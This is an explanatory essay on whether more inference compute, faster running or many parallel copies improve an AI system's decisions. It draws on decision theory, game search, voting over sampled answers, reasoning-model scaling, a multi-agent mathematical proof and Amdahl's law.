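# Whether more inference compute, more speed or more parallel copies improves an AI system's decisions

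## Three ways to spend more computing on one decision

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses computing power at two stages. During training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the output is useful. During inference, the finished model answers questions and carries out tasks, usually with its weights unchanged. The computing it uses at this second stage is called inference compute. Whoever runs the model can vary it from one question to the next by having the model write out a longer line of reasoning, run faster, or run many times at once. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using extra inference compute from learning, because it typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

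In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that capacity to serve AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) was growing 4.6-fold a year, while computing capacity itself was growing 2.6-fold. Whether this growth leads to better decisions, or only more of them, depends partly on what counts as a better decision.

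### What makes a decision good

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated that decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man had died. The physician knew the same things in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered rerun with 692 people, found the bias again.

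Decision analysts regard this as a mistake, because a decision should be judged by what the decision-maker knew at the time. The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called a decision a bet and wrote that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". In the example, the operation was a reasonable bet whether or not the man lived. If those who survive surgery have a life expectancy of 70, it offered 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 further years on average, against 10 without it.

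An evaluator can still learn a good deal about a system's decisions from several hundred results on similar decisions, but almost nothing from one result. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where each card gives a little evidence about the proportion of red cards.

When a question has a known right answer, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Forecasts are probabilities, so they need a different measure. The usual one is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and averages the results over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events given an 80% chance happen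 about 80% of the time. The Brier score rewards calibration, but it also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but scores worse than someone who can also tell the wet days from the dry ones.

The measure for a choice among options is regret, the difference in value between the best available option and the one chosen. Suppose a laboratory can run one of three experiments, with expected values of 10, 8 and 3. A system that picks the second has a regret of 2, and one that picks the third has a regret of 7. An accuracy score would be the same for both choices, since neither is the best. The values must be those a well-informed person would have assigned before the decision. If an investor calculates regret from the share price after it has moved, the result measures the outcome rather than the decision.

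### What a model does at inference

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand of these steps. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the whole process as sampling from a probability distribution over continuations. Because the draw is random, the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

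Each token requires computation, so inference compute is usually measured in tokens. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a system may use on one task. Token counts have become a less exact measure. Fast Company Middle East relayed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of its computation in an internal state rather than in written text, and token counts don't include that computation.

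### Longer thinking, more speed, more copies

With longer thinking, the model writes out more reasoning before it decides, trying an approach, checking steps, backing up and revising. This is serial scaling, which means using more compute on one line of work in which each step builds on the last. Developers offer it as a setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers, describes five levels from "low" to "max" that influence how many tokens a Claude model uses to think, call tools and reply.

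Speed is the number of tokens a system produces per second, regardless of their quality. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster with what the company calls "no change to intelligence or capabilities". For Claude Opus 5.5, it costs $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard rate. Speed can still affect a decision indirectly when there is a deadline. In ten minutes, a system running 2.5 times as fast can do 2.5 times as much thinking or make several attempts in a row, and any gain in quality comes from that additional thinking or those attempts. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that human reading speed was no longer the standard for "fast enough", because models now work in long loops where no person reads each line.

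A copy is one running instance of a model. Several copies can share a machine: *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to count AI minds, notes that a single chip can process several conversations in parallel. It discusses a "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. All copies of a model share the same trained weights, but they differ in their random draws, their instructions and what they have read. The operator decides how much they differ. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that someone who duplicates an agent can copy the weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Because the weights are the same in every case, ten copies are less independent than ten colleagues with separate educations, and they tend to make the same mistakes.

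Parallel scaling means spending more compute on several attempts at the same time by running copies of a system side by side. The copies may work in isolation, or they may form an agent team that exchanges messages and files. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) offered both kinds of scaling as products in July 2026. Its "max" setting gives one line of work more time, and "ultra" coordinates four agents by default. With ultra, the score rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding things on the web.

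Copies and speed also draw on the same machines and electricity, so an operator with a fixed supply of power has to choose between running more copies and running each one faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rates hardware by how many agents it can run at once per megawatt while each one meets a target speed.

### Ten attempts at one question

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20% of its attempts. It gives one particular wrong answer in 50% of attempts and many different wrong answers in the remaining 30%. An operator runs ten copies that do not see one another's work.

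Each attempt fails with probability 0.8, and all ten fail with probability 0.8^10, about 11%. The chance that at least one is right, called pass@10, is therefore about 89%. In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, whether or not the system can tell which. For independent attempts with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A widely cited source for the measure is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which scored programs by running tests on them.

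The formula always rises with k, but sometimes very slowly. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, it takes about 700 attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, solving each further problem with parallel attempts often takes exponentially more compute, and therefore argues for putting more compute into individual answers.

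A system that must submit one answer needs a rule for choosing it. A majority vote picks the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the attempts give it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method as "self-consistency" and reported large gains over a single line of reasoning on all four models it tested. In the example here, voting does worse than asking once. Of ten attempts, about two will be right and about five will agree on the same wrong answer. The right answer gets more votes than that wrong one only about 8% of the time and ties with it about 7% of the time. If a coin flip settles ties, the vote is right about 12% of the time.

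More attempts make this worse. With a hundred, the vote is right less than one time in a thousand, while pass@100 is almost 1. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general result from the law of large numbers. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote eventually returns the answer the model was most likely to give on a single attempt.

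A vote can still settle on the right answer when the success rate is only 20%. If no single wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the right answer would be the most common and the vote would converge on it. The vote fails when errors are concentrated enough to make one wrong answer more common than the right one.

In best-of-k, the system makes k attempts, scores them and submits the one with the highest score. The scores come from a verifier, which is anything that can tell better answers from worse ones, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a scoring model or a person. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the final success rate as the chance that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the chance that the system picks a right one when there is one. With ten attempts, the first factor is 89%. The second depends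 entirely on the verifier, and real verifiers make errors.

| Rule applied to the example | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% |
| Majority vote over ten | 12% |
| Best-of-10, scores carry no information | 20% |
| Best-of-10, verifier never errs | 89% |

The example is extreme, but the gap also appears in measurements. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for 45%, a level it had reached by about the 64th attempt. For more than half of the problems the vote got right, fewer than half of the model's attempts were correct, and the vote succeeded because the wrong attempts gave many different answers. The gap is smaller for stronger models, but it remains. Ma and Zhang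 (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 answers per question from three open reasoning models and found that the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, while the 16 included a right answer in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was present 43% of the time, and in the other cases no rule for choosing among the answers could have helped.

Voting usually helps on some questions in a set and hurts on others, so average accuracy can rise or fall. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on physics questions first rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k copies finds a correct answer, so a high figure doesn't show that the system decided well.

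### Decisions with and without a quick check

For some decisions, the two claims are nearly the same. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof immediately, and a good test suite catches most broken programs. In such domains, a system can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes. Bay and Yearick count these domains as exceptions.

A 70% forecast about next year's election can't be checked until the election, and even then a single result is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. A laboratory that chooses one experiment over another may never learn what the rejected one would have shown. Here, "judgement" means choosing well when no quick check exists. The physician in Baron and Hershey's example could have asked for ten opinions, but nothing available that day would have shown which was right.

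Some actions also cannot be undone, so a check that works only after the action cannot help choose between attempts. Yang and colleagues let their models discard failed attempts in mathematics and programming. For tasks that involved operating apps, where each action changes accounts and files, they had the models compare several plans and carry out only one.

Researchers and developers disagree about how much extra inference compute helps, especially with judgement. Some think more computation improves decisions, including those that nobody can check immediately. Others think speed and parallel copies produce more drafts and finished tasks but don't improve judgement. Still others think training sets the limit, and that inference compute can only bring out what the weights already make possible.

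## The view that more computation makes better decisions

Proponents think a system makes better decisions if it computes more before it acts, and that developers are far from exhausting the gains. Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and now works on reasoning at OpenAI, argued this before language models could reason at length. The argument begins with games, where programmers could vary the amount of computation per move and count the wins.

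### Search in games

A chess program needs some way to score a position, such as counting the pieces, with one point for a pawn and nine for a queen. The simplest program scores the position that follows each legal move and plays the move with the highest score. A program that uses look-ahead search also considers the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on to a chosen depth. It scores only the positions at that depth, then works back to the current position. At each of the opponent's turns, it assumes the opponent will choose the move with the lowest score for the program, and passes that score back. At each of its own turns, it passes back the highest score. It then plays the move with the best resulting score.

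Suppose the crude program's queen can take a pawn that a bishop defends. Taking the pawn would put the program a point ahead, while a quiet move would leave the score at 0, so it takes the pawn. A program that looks one reply further sees that the bishop would then take the queen, leaving it eight points down, so it plays the quiet move. Both programs score positions the same way, but the second decides better because it scores the position after the opponent's reply, when the score includes the loss of the queen.

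Each extra move of depth in a chess search multiplies the work by about 35, because a middlegame position has roughly 35 legal moves. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move, reduces that factor to about 6 at best, so doubling the computing adds about 0.4 of a move of depth. Even so, an old rule of thumb in computer chess put the gain from each doubling at 50 to 70 rating points, with smaller gains once programs became very strong. With a 60-point advantage, the faster version would score about 59% against the slower one. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computing, would add 600 points, roughly the difference between a good club player and a grandmaster.

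Poker is harder to search, because players hide their cards and the value of a move such as a bluff depends on how often a player makes it. For years, poker researchers relied on bigger models instead. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) recalled that the annual contest between research groups had become a competition in scaling. In 2015 his group's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

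Brown and Sandholm (2017) designed a successor, Libratus, that did much of its computing during play. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has 10^161 decision points, far too many to prepare for individually. Libratus first played against itself in a simplified game that grouped similar bets and similar hands together. This produced a "blueprint", a strategy for the whole game that was detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones. Producing the blueprint corresponds to training a language model. During a match, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint through the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it built and solved a finer model of the rest of the hand, which kept every holding separate. If the opponent bet an amount that wasn't in the model, Libratus added it and solved the model again.

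Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus with and without search, which allows a clean comparison. Playing from the blueprint alone, Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is statistically a draw. With search, it won by 63 ± 28. Libratus also beat four specialist professionals by 147 in the same units over 120,000 hands, whereas Claudico had lost to professionals by 91. The match against people is weaker evidence for search because Libratus also extended its blueprint overnight to cover bets that its opponents had favoured.

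Brown took from poker the general lesson that more computation makes better decisions. In a comment reproduced on the personal research page caihuaiguang, he recalls that a later program, Pluribus, ran 28 processor cores for more than 20 seconds per hand, more than the annual contest's rules allowed, and beat human experts. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, which accompanies a 2025 interview with him, equates one unit of inference compute with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in model size. Other estimates for language models are much lower. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute.

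Search improves play in games partly because the rules let a program compute exactly where each move leads. The benefit also depends on the quality of earlier training. Libratus used its blueprint to estimate how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. Brown and Sandholm proved that if those estimates are off by at most Δ, the strategy the search produces loses at most 2Δ more to a perfect opponent than the best strategy it could have found. The guarantee is weak when the blueprint is bad, because Δ is then large.

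They also found a case where more computation made decisions worse. In small versions of poker, where they could calculate exactly how much a strategy would lose to a perfect opponent, they tried a naive search that treated each late part of the game in isolation. It did better than their more careful method in one game, but in another it left the program losing nearly ten times as much as with no search. The naive method assumes that the opponent plays by the blueprint, but a real opponent can play differently. The careful method doesn't make that assumption, and it cut the losses to less than a quarter in every game they tried.

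### Learning to reason at length

A language model answering a question about medicine or law has no rulebook for computing the consequences of each option. In 2023 Brown, then at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, said on the AI company Imbue's podcast that researchers were scaling up training while "the inference cost is still fixed". A ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent. In his Stanford lecture, he described the problem as finding a general way to do for language what search had done for poker and Go. The Go program AlphaGo Zero needed search at play time to reach superhuman strength, and fell well short of that level without it.

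Majority voting, an early attempt to improve answers with more computation, samples several answers to each problem and picks the most common one. On a benchmark of competition problems, Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, scored 33.6% with one answer per problem and 50.3% with majority voting. Brown pointed out that the gain levelled off before 100 samples, as one would expect, because the vote converges on the model's most common answer.

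OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used its extra computation for one long line of reasoning. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a model's attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published the one it used for a similar model, R1-Zero. For each training question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and a program scored each by comparing its final answer with the known solution. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's weights, raising the probability of the text in answers that scored above the average of the 16 and lowering it for those below.

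A model can learn to reason well without being shown examples of good reasoning. If attempts that check a step or try a different method reach the right answer more often, training makes checking and retrying more common. Both add text, and in DeepSeek's training run the answers grew longer as accuracy rose.

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for answering, or inference. Accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute increased roughly a hundredfold. The plot was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about 30 percentage points. If an answer at the lowest level used one unit of compute, the first 30 points took 9 more units and the next 30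 took another 90. Accuracy also rose with reinforcement-learning compute, but only about half as steeply.

The charts were good evidence for Brown's position. They were based on the single answer that o1 submitted, so the gain did not depend on a verifier to pick a good attempt from many. Within that answer, the model seemed to do some of what a chess program does when it searches, abandoning lines that led nowhere. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) described the shift that followed as one from scaling up training to scaling up the compute used in deployment. However, a program can check AIME answers, which are whole numbers, and could also check the answers in DeepSeek's training. Neither result shows how much a longer line of reasoning improves a forecast or a choice of experiment.

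Brown would presumably reply that the range keeps widening. In his lecture he described thinking times growing from seconds for o1 to minutes for its successor o3, hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for current systems, which wrap a model in software that lets it keep working across many sessions. He also argued that very expensive decisions can still be worth buying, since people will pay far more for a life-saving drug than for a chatbot reply, and that what costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

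He also saw a consequence for safety testing. Evaluators typically spend less than $100 checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while a determined government could spend $10 million. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly treats a score that is still rising at the end of a test as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Training is still necessary, even in Brown's view. According to the Latent Space notes, he says reasoning became useful only after GPT-4, because a weaker model gained little from being told to think. The open question for those who share his view is how much useful reasoning a given amount of training can support.

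### Gains beyond the compute used in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that most discussion of inference compute conflates two situations. In both, a developer might train a model by reinforcement learning with a limit of, say, 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task. In the first, the finished model improves as it gets more tokens, up to 100,000, and then stops improving. In the second, it keeps improving at a million or a billion tokens, even though it never reasoned at such lengths in training. Tillman calls the second situation "compute extrapolation".

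Whether the gains continue beyond the maximum compute used in training matters a good deal to the view that more computation makes better decisions. An operator with a large budget can buy better performance than the system reached in training only if they do continue.

Tillman's reference point is the number N such that 99% of all training compute went into tasks that used N arithmetic operations or fewer. He doesn't use the largest training task because one unusual task could set that maximum. In his example, every task in a training run uses 10^17 operations except one that uses 10^21, and the model could hardly have learned much about long work from that single task. The exact percentage is unimportant to him, as long as nearly all the learning happened below N.

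He then proposes two measurements. One is the ceiling, the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so a system that stops improving at 20 times N has a ceiling of 20. In many cases he expects no ceiling, or one in the thousands or higher.

The slope compares the usefulness of compute beyond N with its usefulness below N. One fits a curve f to the scores below N, extends it, and measures the fraction p of the predicted further gain that the model achieves. The score observed at a larger amount of compute C then equals f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]. If a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, the extended curve predicts 70% at 100 times N. If the model actually scores 62%, it has gained 12 of the predicted 20 points, so p is 0.6. At p = 1, compute would be as useful beyond the training range as within it, and at p = 0, extra compute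 beyond that range would be useless. Tillman expects p to fall as the distance from N grows.

He places o1 and DeepSeek's R1 among the models whose gains stopped at the training maximum. He thinks developers began to get past it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some domains, and he expects further progress from better handling of long working records and from larger groups of agents. He acknowledges that this history is hard for outsiders to confirm, because the companies do not publish how much compute each training task used. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate N or tell which kind of model a rising curve belongs to, so in practice only a developer can make his measurements.

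### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI tried out this view on a very large scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's agents proved that such a breakdown can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth outside force.

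According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, plus some easier problems. They divided the agents into groups, within which agents could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of the same problem, so some looked for a proof that flows stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle one of the easier problems, a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.

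The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution to build on, and replaced the model with a further-trained version when one became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and feed them back as new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the 4.9 million messages across all the problems, and about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens.

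Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post that shares OpenAI's title, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, of which the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. OpenAI used a different, unreleased model, so the actual cost may differ substantially.

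The Euler result took about 50 of the run's 88 hours, so the concentrated effort that followed lasted at most about 38. In 38 hours, 10,000 agents put in 380,000 hours of work between them, which would take one agent at the same speed 43 years. This volume of work is the copies' clearest contribution, since a single line of reasoning could not have produced 130 billion tokens in that week. The copies also let the researchers pursue the proof and the disproof at the same time without having to guess which was right.

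OpenAI reported no smaller run on Navier–Stokes with the same model and the same prompts, so it's impossible to tell whether the problem needed 130 billion tokens. Perhaps 1,000 agents would have solved it that weekend, or 100 agents by the end of the year. The Euler run can't fill the gap, because between Euler and Navier–Stokes OpenAI increased the number of agents about a hundredfold, improved the model, gave the agents a solved neighbouring problem and circulated the best ideas between groups. Any of these changes might have been decisive. It's also unclear from the message count how much the agents gained from talking to one another. They produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so unless the messages were enormous, most of the writing was work that agents did on their own.

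The agents also started from a strong position. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had learned to build a breakdown out of an infinite cascade of well-behaved layers. Their construction did not meet the prize conditions because the outside force was rough. The remaining step was to make the force smooth, which was hard but much narrower than the original question.

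Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working along the same lines, and by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of breakdown for the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Willison, they had spent almost a year on the project and used Claude and Codex heavily. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's agents solved the version without a force, but it does suggest that a small team with commercial tools could make progress in this area, given many months. The rumour of their work also gave OpenAI a reason, which more agents could not have supplied, to think that problems of this kind could now be solved.

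The most interesting decision in this episode for the question of judgement may be the one to drop the other Millennium problems and concentrate on Navier–Stokes. People made that choice, using the Euler result as evidence, and no proof checker could have confirmed it in advance. OpenAI did not test whether its agents would have chosen the same way. The agents contributed a proof, which could be checked in Lean.

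### Intelligence as a property of groups

Brown's first argument for running many agents is that it saves time. Each step in a long line of reasoning has to wait for the one before, so delay eventually becomes the bottleneck. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait, though it usually gets less out of each unit of compute. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on his talk, describes serial compute as providing depth and parallel compute as providing breadth. Brown also thinks that billions of long-lived agents will build a civilisation by specialising and sharing what they know, as billions of people did over thousands of years.

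Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) offer a theory behind this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that intelligence has always been a property of groups more than of individuals, and that its major advances came from new ways of combining minds. Among primates, they write, intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each human generation start from what the last one had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions that outlast their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and who served a system that was, in their terms, more intelligent than he was.

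They think the same thing happens inside a single language model. In experiments with two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that the written reasoning often reads like a discussion between people with different points of view who question and correct each other. When the researchers deliberately strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved, so they regard it as a cause of good reasoning and not just a style. The pattern also became more common during reinforcement learning, even though the training rewarded only right answers.

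This is awkward support for the view that more computation is enough, because Evans and colleagues say that such models do not improve simply by "thinking longer". They argue that productive disagreement helps, and that a longer text without it would waste tokens. They also want developers to put as much effort into the institutions that agents work in as into the agents themselves. A court, for example, works because judge, attorney and jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They imagine agents that split into copies, take on different parts of a problem, argue, and merge their results.

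The historical part of the argument is an analogy, and it fits copies of one model less well than it fits people. A village or a research group gains from its numbers partly because its members have seen different things, and Evans and colleagues describe intelligence as the interaction of "distinctive, distributed perspectives". Ten thousand copies of one model have the same weights, so their perspectives differ much less. The experiments on reasoning models are more direct evidence, but they concern several voices within one line of reasoning, where each voice has access to everything the others have written. Separate agents have to pass their discoveries along in messages, and Evans and colleagues concede that researchers have hardly begun to apply what they know about team size, hierarchy and division of labour to AI reasoning.

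## The view that speed and copies add output but not judgement

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". He clearly expected that it would not. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in about nine hours. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely thinks faster than a person, and "strong superhumanity" for one that surpasses people in more than speed.

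Vinge thought speed could matter. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors, and who could therefore spend a year planning an escape while about half a minute passed for them. The extra time helps because the prisoner, unlike the dog, has a human mind and can already make plans.

Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. Sceptics about speed and copies think a language model is in the dog's position when a decision is beyond its understanding. A person would learn from a thousand years of experience, but a model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it keeps only what it writes down. The dog is an extreme case, though, because it has no chance of solving an equation, while OpenAI's o1 got about 20% of its competition problems right with little thinking and about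 80% with a lot. The comparison is therefore a good guide only where a model's chance of success stays near zero however long it thinks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a finer distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to a baker who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't.

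Bostrom also argued that each of the three forms could eventually do the work of the others, because each could lead to the other two. A fast mind could spend a thousand subjective years designing a better mind and then give it the problem. He therefore thought the forms had the same indirect reach, which includes whatever a system could accomplish by first creating another kind of system. They differ in direct reach, which covers only the tasks a system handles well as it is. A collective, for example, does best on work that splits into parts.

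In this way, speed and copies can indirectly lead to better judgement. The starting mind must already be able to do the research, which the dog cannot. The better decisions also come from the new system, so a company that has to decide today gains nothing from a system its model might build later.

Speed is also a better substitute for numbers than the reverse. In the reading-group guide's example, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to divide the task and spend time communicating. The guide therefore suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. Groups often have an advantage because their members know different things, but this advantage is smaller for copies of one model, which start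 with the same knowledge. A single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

### What speed changes

With the same model, prompt and number of tokens, a faster system draws its answer from the same probability distribution and delivers it sooner. If 1,000 tokens of reasoning give a 70% chance of a right answer at 100 tokens a second, they give the same chance at 1,000 tokens a second, and the wait falls from ten seconds to one.

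Some tests make this easy to see because they aren't timed. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar turn-based environments, where it has to explore and work out the goal. One measure is the number of actions the system takes, which doesn't change when a model runs faster. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each environment in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan. A faster version of a weaker model would have made the same poor moves sooner. More thinking before each move might have helped the weaker model, but that gain would have come from deeper reasoning rather than speed.

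Under a deadline, a faster model can do more reasoning, but the benefit depends on how much the extra tokens improve accuracy. In ten minutes, a model that produces 100 tokens a second can write 60,000 tokens, and one that produces 1,000 a second can write 600,000. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 percentage points of accuracy, as it did for o1 on the AIME, the faster model scores 30 points higher. If accuracy rises at that rate but levels off at 120,000 tokens, the faster model gains only about 9 points. If accuracy levels off at 60,000 tokens, the faster model only reaches the same accuracy sooner. The AIME rate comes from problems with checkable answers, so it may not hold for forecasts.

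Speed can also improve a forecast without any extra thinking. If a forecast is due at noon and takes an hour to produce, the forecaster can only use news available by eleven. A system ten times as fast can start at 11:54 and use another 54 minutes of news, even if its reasoning is no better.

Speed adds little when a decision has to wait for the outside world. Suppose an agent takes an hour to design an experiment that then runs for 23 hours. Making the agent ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 24 hours to 23.1, so it completes 379 experiments a year instead of 365. The gain is the same if a manager takes those 23 hours to read and approve each plan. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers who expect AI scientists to run short of "physical resources and empirical validation" before they run short of plausible ideas.

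The agent could instead still take the full hour and use its speed to fit in ten hours' worth of thought. If longer thinking leads to better experiments, 365 well-chosen ones could easily be worth more than 379 ordinary ones. Any such gain would come from the longer thinking, and speed would only provide the time for it.

### The part of a task that cannot be divided

Copies face a limit of their own, even when nothing outside the computer causes a delay. Suppose one agent needs time T to finish a task. A share s of the work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, so extra agents can't shorten it. The remaining share, 1 − s, divides perfectly among n agents. The serial part still takes sT, and the rest now takes (1 − s)T/n. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

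speed-up = T / (sT + (1 − s)T/n) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, (1 − s)/n approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. The formula is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors.

Suppose a task takes one agent 100 hours, 5 of which are serial work that can't be split among agents. Ten agents finish in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. A hundred agents need 5.95 hours, and a thousand need about 5.1, so the last 900 agents save only 51 minutes. No number of agents can finish in less than 5 hours, so a serial share of 5% caps the speed-up at 20 times. Making a single agent ten times as fast would cut the job to 10 hours, because it shortens the serial work too.

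The cap applies to one task of fixed size. An operator with a thousand unrelated tasks can give one to each copy and finish them all in about the time one takes, so sceptics accept that copies add output. They doubt that copies help with a single hard decision, where most steps may depend on earlier ones.

Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are complete, and simulates how groups of agents work through it. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If a task has 100 one-hour steps and the longest chain contains 20 of them, a group can finish at most five times as fast as one agent. In Chai's networks, deeper steps generally take longer. If each step in that chain took two hours, one agent would need 120 hours for the whole task and a group would need at least 40, so the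 group could be at most three times as fast.

Chai rates each run by coverage, the share of steps the agents finish, and by the highest value among those steps. The two can grow at very different rates. Suppose each agent contributes one idea and the values of the ideas follow a bell curve. The best of 10 ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 multiplies the output by 100 but improves the best idea by only about 1.4 standard deviations. Even this gain assumes that the ideas are independent and that somebody can tell which is best.

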